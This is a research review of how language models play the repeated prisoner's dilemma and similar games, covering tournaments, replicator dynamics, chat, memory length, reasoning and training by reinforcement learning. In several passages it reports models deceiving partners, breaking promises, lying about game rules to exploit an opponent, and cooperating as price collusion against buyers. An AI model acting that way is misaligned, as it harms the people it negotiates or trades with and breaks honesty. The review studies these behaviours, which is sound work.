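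The exception was the tournament with a 75% chance of ending. Gemini defected almost every time, which is the best strategy in theory, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. The only survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. It defected against Gemini in every round, so every player in the final population earned 1 point per round.

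GPT-4o mini cooperated at a higher rate in this tournament than in the others, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as a collapse into unconditional cooperation. But the rate could have risen without a change of strategy, because three-quarters of the matches ended after one round and most of the model's moves were therefore opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will cooperate at a higher rate when matches are shorter. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when a match was unlikely to continue past the first round.

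Payne and Alloui-Cros also describe a 25% termination probability as an "equilibrium sweet spot", because the populations hardly changed. Their rounding rule probably explains much of this stability. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored at least about 12% above average, and lost one only if it scored at least about 13% below. Smaller differences had no effect, however many phases they lasted. Under replicator dynamics without rounding, their effects would have accumulated.

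The seventh tournament had a δ of 0.9 and 20 players, four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. They differed in how they dealt with defections:

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting its partner | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
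| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 6 |

The most forgiving model finished just behind the least forgiving model and ahead of GPT-4o mini, so forgiveness alone does not explain the ranking. Each tournament also ran only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be luck.

These patterns are better read as descriptions of a few small models than as what Payne and Alloui-Cros call the companies' "strategic fingerprints". OpenAI's models were the trusting ones here, but GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini hardly cooperated in Affonso's later experiments.

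### The models' reasons for their moves

The models had to explain each move before making it. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a random tenth of these explanations by whether the player mentioned how long the game might last and whether it considered what kind of opponent it faced. Gemini mentioned the length of the game more often than OpenAI's models did. Payne and Alloui-Cros report overall rates of about 95% and 76%, but their breakdown by tournament implies roughly 70% and 58%. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned its length in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10.

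In one explanation from that tournament, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and argued for cooperation on that basis. In another tournament, an OpenAI model's opponent had just defected, but the model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and it cooperated again. Both moves fit the models' mistaken reasoning rather than the facts. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models reach their decisions through written reasoning rather than inventing reasons afterwards.

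Their statistical evidence is weaker. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when the explanation was classified as considering the opponent and never when it was not. But one of the two classifiers counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves as considering the opponent. An explanation such as "they defected, so I will too" would qualify, and a model that retaliates will usually write something similar. A stronger test would alter the explanation before the model chose its move and see whether the move changed.

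### Counting wins and adding up points

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. The main text does not name the models. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, a length both players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins.

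Matches won are a poor measure of a strategy's success in this game. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after its opponent does. Yet it won Axelrod's tournaments on total points. A constant defector never loses a match but can still finish with a low total.

Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy partway through a match and compared the models with ten people. They write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in their table the models recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The payoffs in the table also cannot be points per round, because a player that cooperated in 81% of rounds could average at most 3.4 points, and the table gives 4.25. The study is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with classic strategies or people.

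Pal and colleagues ranked their five models by total points. They calculated how the strategies they had inferred from single replies would score against each other, without running new matches. They did this for 15 versions of the game, which varied the cost of cooperation, the chance of ending and the prompt (the original or "Play like a pro"). Claude Sonnet 4, which mostly played Forgiver, won 12 of the 15 tournaments when each strategy also played itself and 11 when it did not, and it finished in the top three every time.

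A constant defector can exploit Forgiver, but none of the five models played that way. With the original prompt, four of them never defected first, so every match among those four gave both players 3 points per round. The ranking depended on how each handled Gemini 2.5 Pro, which opened with a defection 18% of the time. After such an opening, Forgiver soon offers cooperation again, whereas GPT-4o's grim trigger defects for the rest of the match. At a δ of 0.99, the reply counts imply that Claude would score about 13 points more than GPT-4o, out of roughly 300, in a match with Gemini.

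Adding one constant defector to the field would have reversed their order. Claude would expect about 50 points against it and GPT-4o about 99.

### Models that write whole strategies

In the experiments described so far, a model chose one move at a time. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to write complete strategies, which they turned into Python programs. One advantage is that a user can read and test a strategy before an agent uses it.

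Researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The second had the model criticise and rewrite its default strategy. The third described a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, without mentioning game theory. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics hiding their findings from colleagues. It stopped refusing when the story was set in commercial engineering instead.

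The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Those that GPT-4o wrote under the default prompt earned the following points per round:

| Match | First strategy's points | Second strategy's points |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive against neutral | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 3.00 |
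| Cooperative against neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Neutral against neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggressive strategies outscored every cooperative or neutral opponent they met, but did badly overall because they missed the 3 points per round that the others earned by cooperating with each other. Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues think this may reflect a bias towards cooperation from the models' training.

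To see which attitude would spread, they used a Moran process, a model of evolution in a small population. Twelve agents play one another, and each draws a new strategy with its attitude for every match. The program then picks an agent to copy, with probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

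When the population started with four agents of each type, GPT-4o's aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This is because, by the scores in the table, an aggressive agent in that mix averages about 2.08 points per round and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other type at the start, aggressive and cooperative agents both average 1.94, and the aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their starting share. Cooperative agents need enough of their own kind to play with, as tit-for-tat did in the replicator example.

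### Newer models and noise

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The next table gives the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over, for strategies written under the default prompt. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped from cooperation to defection or the reverse.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
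|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The main result held up. When there was no noise and each type of agent started in equal numbers, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. Also without noise, the default strategies of the newer Claude and GPT models resisted an aggressive majority better than those of their predecessors.

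Noise removed most of the cooperators' advantage. It raised the share of aggressive takeovers for every new model under every prompt, in both starting mixes. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the share rose from 13% to 29% when the starting mix was equal, and from 42% to 65% when most agents started out aggressive. Both figures with noise are close to what chance alone would produce, so noise seems to give aggressive agents little advantage of their own. When cooperators retaliate for accidental defections, they lose many of the rounds of mutual cooperation that put them ahead.

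Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy raised the scores of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones for all four new models. Both papers describe this as a danger. But "aggressive" refers to the instruction the model was given, and some of the rewritten strategies were not very aggressive. Under the default prompt, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 point per round against each other because both constantly defected. After rewriting, they earned 2.43, so a population taken over by such agents would be much better off than the label suggests.

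Zúñiga Bolívar finds that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. Google's two models don't fit this claim well, since they differed significantly from each other under the default prompt. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o program every strategy, while in the new experiment each company's model programmed its own, so differences in coding could be mistaken for differences in strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this and also cites a conflicting later study by Willis and colleagues, in which newer language models made outcomes worse with hundreds of agents and a different model of evolution.

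### Changing partners, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile, using the same six models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the traveller's dilemma and a public goods game.

- **Reputation.** Each player meets a new partner every round and sees what that partner did in earlier rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the partner's previous partners, and so can tell whether a past defection was a punishment.
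- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it pays 2 points instead of 1 if the other player delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and being exploited earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation strictly dominates defection.

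Under the last two rules, the models each proposed a mediator or contract, voted on the proposals, and then played under the winning one. Every rule allows a subgame-perfect equilibrium with full cooperation, although the proof for reputation requires the fuller version of that rule and an unlimited record.

The table puts the four games on a common scale, where 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. It also gives points per round for the prisoner's dilemma alone, where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 2. "Equal mix" means every model is equally common, and "after selection" means after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

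| Rule | Four games, equal mix | Four games, after selection | Prisoner's dilemma, equal mix | Prisoner's dilemma, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Repetition with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | – | 1.41 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – | 1.36 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
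| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Cooperation was much lower when partners changed. With the simpler reputation record, the models achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain in the trust game but only 4% in the traveller's dilemma. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time. A few defections can therefore spread, because a player that punishes one partner has a bad record when it meets the next. Cooperation was slightly lower with the fuller record, even though that record should have helped with this problem. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly, which would also fit their finding that showing fewer past rounds improved results.

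Contracts did better than mediation in the equal mix mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator, even after the group had chosen a good one. But a contract can divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while several other models earned more than they would have under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

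### What selection changes

Tewolde and colleagues used the average scores from matches already played to calculate how the mix of models would change over 1,000 steps if users kept moving to better-scoring models. The models did not learn during these steps. Their version of replicator dynamics increases shares exponentially with score, but the principle is the same as in the worked example.

In the one-shot game, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated often. As it disappeared, the other models lost the extra points they had earned by defecting against it, and the average score fell almost to the level of universal defection.

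When a game is repeated, a model that exploits its partner soon faces retaliation, while two models that reliably cooperate earn the full reward every round. Models that cooperated well with those whose share of the population was growing therefore became more common too. Average scores rose most in the two games where the models had started badly. The average rose from 1.17 to 1.50 points in the public goods game and from 3.08 to 5.00 in the traveller's dilemma, in both cases the most that full cooperation allows.

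The figure of 0.99 describes how well the surviving models do with one another, and one or two models may make up nearly the whole population. A market in which many different agents keep meeting is closer to the equal mix, where the figure with repetition was 0.59. The 0.99 result also depends on starting with enough cooperative partners, because universal defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game and a population that began close to it could stay there.

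Tewolde and colleagues report no selection results for reputation. Replicator dynamics requires a score for each model against every other model, but under reputation a match's outcome also depends on whom the players met before.

### Competition between groups

Some researchers explain human cooperation with strangers by a combination of repeated dealings and rivalry between groups. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with three small open-weight models, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Each tournament had six players, all running the same model, and three versions:

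- In the first, everyone played everyone, and the prompt asked for the highest personal score.
- In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and the prompt asked for the highest team score.
- In the third, the teams remained but everyone played everyone, and the prompt asked for both.

Players could leave a match early. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. To measure cooperation with strangers, the researchers hid the opponent's identity and team in the first round of each match.

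Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third version, both overall and in first rounds. Cogito was the exception and was especially cooperative when teams met only rivals. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito understood the game less well.

Rivalry may not be the cause, because adding teams also changed the players' goal. Six of the 15 matches in the third version were between teammates. With the payoffs in the prompt (5, 3, 1 and 0), two teammates add 6 points to the team's score if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player that cares about the team's score should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so these matches pose no dilemma. This could raise overall cooperation even if the models ignored the rival team. It could also raise cooperation in first rounds, since an unidentified opponent might be a teammate. Giving players a team goal without a rival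 team would help separate the two explanations.

### Cooperation at the expense of others

The payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma lists only the two players' points. If their moves also affect someone else, mutual cooperation can be bad overall. Suppose the two delivery firms' agents set prices instead of exchanging road reports. Cooperating then means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other firm. A firm that undercuts gains customers today but may face a low price from its rival tomorrow, so the strategies that sustain honest reports can also sustain high prices, which the firms' customers have to pay.

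Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion, and their traveller's dilemma game is an example. They describe it as two sellers each choosing a price between $2 and $5, where the cheaper seller wins part of the other's market. In the one-shot game, competition kept the sellers' average payoff at 2.19, close to the 2 points each earns when both charge the lowest price. With repetition and selection, the average reached 5.00, which counts as full cooperation on the benchmark's scale but means that buyers always paid the highest price.

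## Messages, memory and training that change cooperation

Mediators and contracts change the rules of the game. An experimenter can also keep the rules and change the player, by altering the messages it can send to its partner, how much of the past it sees, whether it reasons before it moves, or its training. Many such changes raise a model's cooperation rate, but a higher rate is not always an improvement. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat score equally well with a cooperative partner, but tit-for-tat does better against a constant defector. Turning tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators would never lower their cooperation rate, but it would leave them open to exploitation. The changed model's response to defection therefore matters too.

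### Why talk can help

Suppose the two delivery agents can exchange messages before they send their reports, but nothing enforces their promises. Economists call this cheap talk. In a one-shot game it should make no difference. Each agent wants the other to cooperate, whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so both honest and dishonest agents would promise to cooperate and the promise would carry no information. Even an agent that believed the promise would earn more by defecting.

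In a repeated game with a high enough δ, a player wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that its partner will, and a message can supply that confidence. Andres calculates how much this helps a player who is choosing between grim trigger and always defect. Let *g* be the normalised temptation, *l* the normalised loss and *p* the player's belief that its partner plays grim trigger. Cooperation is then worthwhile if

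δ ≥ [*p*(*g* − *l*) + *l*] / [*p*(1 + *g* − *l*) + *l*].

For the delivery firms, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0.5, so a message that raises a player's belief from one-half to three-quarters lowers the required δ from 0.6 to 0.54. No message can lower it below the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5.

Andres tested how chat affects cooperation among 132 students, with δ at 0.75. T, R and P were 100, 90 and 80, and S was either 70 or 0. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a student had to be at least 33% confident that their partner would cooperate when S was 70, and 80% confident when it was 0. Some students could chat freely for a minute before the first round. At both values of S, chat raised their stated belief that the partner would cooperate and their own cooperation in the first round. In the final game, students who could chat still cooperated less when S was 0 than when it was 70, so chat had reduced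 their doubts about their partners but not removed them.

Andres allowed no messages after the first round, so that students could not apologise for a defection and renegotiate. In theory, apologies can end a cycle of retaliation that began by accident, but a player who expects its partner to accept an apology has less to fear from defecting.

### Models that can explain a defection

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) let models send a message in every round. All players were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, but every match lasted 30 rounds. Each intended move had a 10% chance of being flipped, and the prompt included a warning that players sometimes made unintended moves.

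Each player had a private persona. Neutral players' only goal was to maximise their payoff, benevolent players were not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive players were to mislead their partner for their own benefit. After choosing its move, a player could write one sentence, which its partner read before the next round, so it could excuse its last move as well as promise its next one. Each pairing of personas played 15 matches with messages and 15 without.

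Messages made neutral players more forgiving. After mutual defection, their chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9% to 22%. If two players decided independently, both would return in the same round less than 1% of the time without messages and about 5% of the time with them. Messages can raise that rate further by helping players pick the same round. In one match, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. In a match without messages, two neutral players each forgave while the other was retaliating, and both ended up defecting permanently.

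Neutral players broke 1.1% of their promises, benevolent players broke none, and deceptive players broke 84%. The last figure shows how well the model followed an instruction to deceive, but it is little evidence of how often the model would lie without one.

The table gives the average points per round for the player on the left. Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not say whether these scores come from matches with messages, but the scores fit their results for those matches.

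| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive players earned the least against every type of opponent, because their partners soon stopped cooperating with them. Players therefore still gain from messages when a partner lies. But cooperation was still far from complete. With this much noise, two players who always intended to cooperate would average 2.89 points. Even with messages, benevolent players intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds. They also outscored the neutral players they met, so they exploited those partners more often than those partners exploited them.

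When Tirapongprasert and colleagues modelled the personas with replicator dynamics, messages moved the population towards benevolent players and drove out deceptive ones. To allow for the small number of matches, they repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples, so its stability is likely but not certain.

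Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game where a shared supply of apples ran out unless enough players gave up their harvest to clean. With one deceptive player and three benevolent ones, messages raised the deceiver's average from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round and lowered each benevolent player's average from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often harvested after promising to clean. The others could punish it only by letting the apples run out for everyone, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with one particular partner.

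### When a longer history reduces cooperation

In theory, seeing more of the past should not make cooperation harder. A player who sees 80 rounds can ignore all but the last two, so every equilibrium that works with a short history is still available, and a longer history makes others possible. However, the theory does not predict which equilibrium players will reach, and the additional ones include long feuds as well as cooperation.

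In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. Seven open-weight models each played copies of themselves in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. The prompts asked them to reason step by step, aim for long-term rewards and expect a 99% chance of another round. Matches could last up to 500 rounds. The table shows some of the cooperation rates.

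| Game | Model | 0 rounds visible | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mistral-7B | 82% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The other five models | 3–54% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Trust game | Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 45% | 20% | 10% |

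Liu and colleagues count a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines are small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game. Only two of the seven models showed a decline in the prisoner's dilemma, so the "curse" in the paper's title describes the other games better.

Their explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation. A long history keeps both players' moves in the prompt for many rounds, and as defections accumulate there, the model reasons less about future benefits and more about past harm. Suppose, for example, that a player defects whenever it can see a defection by its partner, and the partner defects once, in round 10. If the player sees the last two rounds, it cooperates again in round 13. If it sees the last 80, it does not cooperate again until round 91. A short history therefore forces a player to forgive,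 even if its rule for reacting to defections is harsh.

Liu and colleagues first tested the explanation by counting words in the models' written reasoning. With longer histories, models used fewer words about trust and mutual benefit but about as many about betrayal and risk. At 80 rounds, the share of forward-looking words was 0.50 where cooperation had held up and 0.34 where it had not. This is only a correlation, and players who are already cooperating have more reason to write about future benefits.

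They then replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The content of the history therefore matters more than its length. A false history would be a dangerous remedy, though, because a model that reciprocates well should cooperate after 78 cooperative rounds. If its partner had really defected in all of them, the edited record would expose the model to more exploitation.

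In another test, one copy of a model saw two rounds of history and the other saw 80. The copy with the longer history cooperated less, and for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game the gap was 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues treat the copy with the shorter history as the healthier player, but it may be losing points by continuing to cooperate with a less cooperative partner.

Finally, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, which was not in the training data. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in all circumstances. Matches between copies of the model cannot rule this out, because two unconditional cooperators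 would also cooperate 100% of the time. Playing the fine-tuned model against a constant defector would show whether it can still retaliate.

### Does reasoning help?

Liu and colleagues also ran the games without written reasoning and conclude that reasoning generally makes the decline worse. In their most striking example, the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation was 100% without reasoning and 7% with it. For each model, they chose the game with the largest gap as the example, and their full results are more mixed. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B achieved none of the possible gain without reasoning and about half of it with reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B earned about the same either way.

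When two copies of Gemma played the prisoner's dilemma without seeing the history of moves, they cooperated almost every time without reasoning and defected almost every time with it. Defecting was better play because neither copy could respond to the other's moves and there was no future cooperation to protect, but the change would have looked like a failure if measured only by cooperation rate.

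*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) provides a better test because the opponents were fixed programs with known best replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, played 50 games against each of five programs. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stated chance of another round was 70%, and the model could see the last ten rounds. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model did not have this information.

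The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence to follow a decision as it formed. Each time, they asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which program the opponent was and one about the next move, and read the probabilities the model gave each answer. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end.

| Opponent | Opponent identified, before | Opponent identified, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
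|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the choice of move against four opponents and made it much worse against tit-for-tat. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation with most opponents, and afterwards it leaned towards defection with all of them. Defection is the best reply to the three programs that ignore the model's moves. It is also the best reply to grim trigger once the model has defected, so the high score there is partly a result of the model having already ended cooperation. Tit-for-tat was the only opponent that would always have rewarded a return to cooperation.

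The model often identified tit-for-tat correctly and then rejected it. In 94.6% of the rounds it ended with the wrong answer about this opponent, it had reached the right one earlier in the same reasoning. In one example, it treated tit-for-tat as almost certain until it reread one of its own past defections, then dropped the idea a few sentences later. The researchers describe this as premature commitment to a wrong belief.

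Part of the difficulty is a lack of evidence. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and always defect have produced identical histories, so the model cannot tell them apart by reasoning alone. It would have to cooperate once and see how the opponent responded. That would lose it 1 point, but if the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 2 extra points in each later round, or about 4.7 points in total with δ at 0.7. Cooperating once is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. In the last ten rounds, the model put that chance at 43% on average, yet it usually defected. The average combines games where the model was fairly sure of tit-for-tat with games where it had ruled it out, but it still suggests that the model gave too little weight to what it could learn by cooperating.

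Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model had not written, using a method that estimates which words its internal activity is making more likely. In one game against tit-for-tat, forms of "exploit" appeared among the top candidates 605 tokens before the model wrote the word. The prospect of being exploited may therefore have influenced the model's decision before it appeared in the text. The researchers did not alter this internal activity, so they cannot show that it caused the model's defection.

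The effect of reasoning on cooperation varies when the game is repeated. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated game, Gemini 3 Flash did equally well with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model exploited weak opponents but lost the benefits of cooperating with an opponent that reciprocated.

### Why two learners drift to defection

Developers can also train a model on the game itself by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that led to high scores more likely. If two models learn this way and each treats the other's behaviour as fixed, both tend to end up defecting.

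A simple case shows why. Let one learner cooperate with probability *x* in every round and the other with probability *y*. With the delivery payoffs, the first learner's expected score per round is

1 + 4*y* − *x* − *xy*.

If *y* stays fixed, the slope of this score with respect to *x* is −(1 + *y*). This is always negative, so the learner lowers *x*. The other learner lowers *y* for the same reason. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.9 and, at each step, each learner changes its own by a tenth of its slope.

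| Step | Probability of cooperating | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |

Each step would help a learner if its partner's behavior stayed fixed, but because both learners change, both end up worse off. If they could raise their probabilities of cooperating together, both would gain.

Only strong retaliation can reverse the incentive to defect. If δ and both probabilities are 0.9, and we count only the effect on the next round, a learner gains from cooperating only if its partner is at least 68 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Learners that start with a weaker tendency to reciprocate may lose it before it can benefit them.

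In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All the models began with some cooperation and moved towards constant defection. Every game lasted ten rounds, and a fixed length could itself encourage defection, but the researchers report that random lengths made no difference.

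### Rewards for moral behaviour

Training can reward something other than the model's own points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The deontological (duty-based) reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

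These rules have different effects when the partner defects. In Tennant and colleagues' game, the players score a combined 4 points if one cooperates and the other defects, but 2 if both defect. The utilitarian reward therefore favours cooperating forever with a partner who always defects. The deontological rule applies only after the partner has cooperated, so after a defection it gives the model no reason to retaliate or forgive. If a developer combined this rule with the model's own points, using the delivery payoffs and a penalty of 3, defecting against a cooperator would earn 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 for cooperating. After the partner defected, the model could defend itself without penalty. The combined reward is therefore closer to tit-for-tat.

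Tennant and colleagues report that such training can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carry over to other games of the same kind. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these results don't show the model learned a general principle, because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too long. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports from a review of earlier work that moral constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier to exploit.

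A model can also learn a moral rule by imitation, without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that calculates the best choices for a selfish or a moral player and then trains GPT-4o to copy them. The training game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other, so it did not test how the model would handle repeated defection.

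Piche and colleagues directly tested a reward for joint points by training Qwen-2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split, a ten-round negotiation game. Two players exchange messages about how much they value some coins, and then each proposes how many to take. The table shows average points per round.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a model trained on its own points | That opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
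| Own points only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The model that learned to maximise joint points cooperated almost perfectly with its copy, but a selfish opponent scored nearly three times as many points as it did. Its training method would have ranked best of the three if judged by cooperation alone.

### Training for a partner that also learns

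The method in the last row of the table takes the partner's interests into account conditionally. It belongs to research on opponent shaping, in which a learner accounts for how its behaviour will influence what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat with small neural networks, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

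Advantage Alignment is cheaper. It uses each player's advantage, meaning how much better a move turned out for that player than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the learner's own advantage in that round, *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ*A*₂(*t*)[γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …].

*A*₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives recent rounds more weight. The bracket summarises how well the learner has been doing. Training favours moves that help the partner when the bracket is positive and moves that hurt the partner when it is negative.

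Piche and colleagues' method rewards reciprocity directly, so the learner does not have to discover it. Their settings for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the learner had an advantage of −2 in the previous round because its partner exploited it. If cooperating now would give the partner an advantage of +1, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × −2) = −0.81, which discourages cooperation. If the learner's previous advantage had been +2, the term would have been +0.81, which encourages cooperation.

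In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 points per round with a copy of itself after this training, and exactly 1 when the researchers removed the added term. Against a partner that always defected, the fully trained model lost only in the first round and then defected too. In one recorded game, it retaliated against a defection and returned to cooperation when its partner did. This is much stronger evidence of reciprocity than a high score between copies.

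Piche and colleagues then trained new models to beat a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the game's rules. The model trained against an opponent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate, since exploitation did not bring a higher reward.

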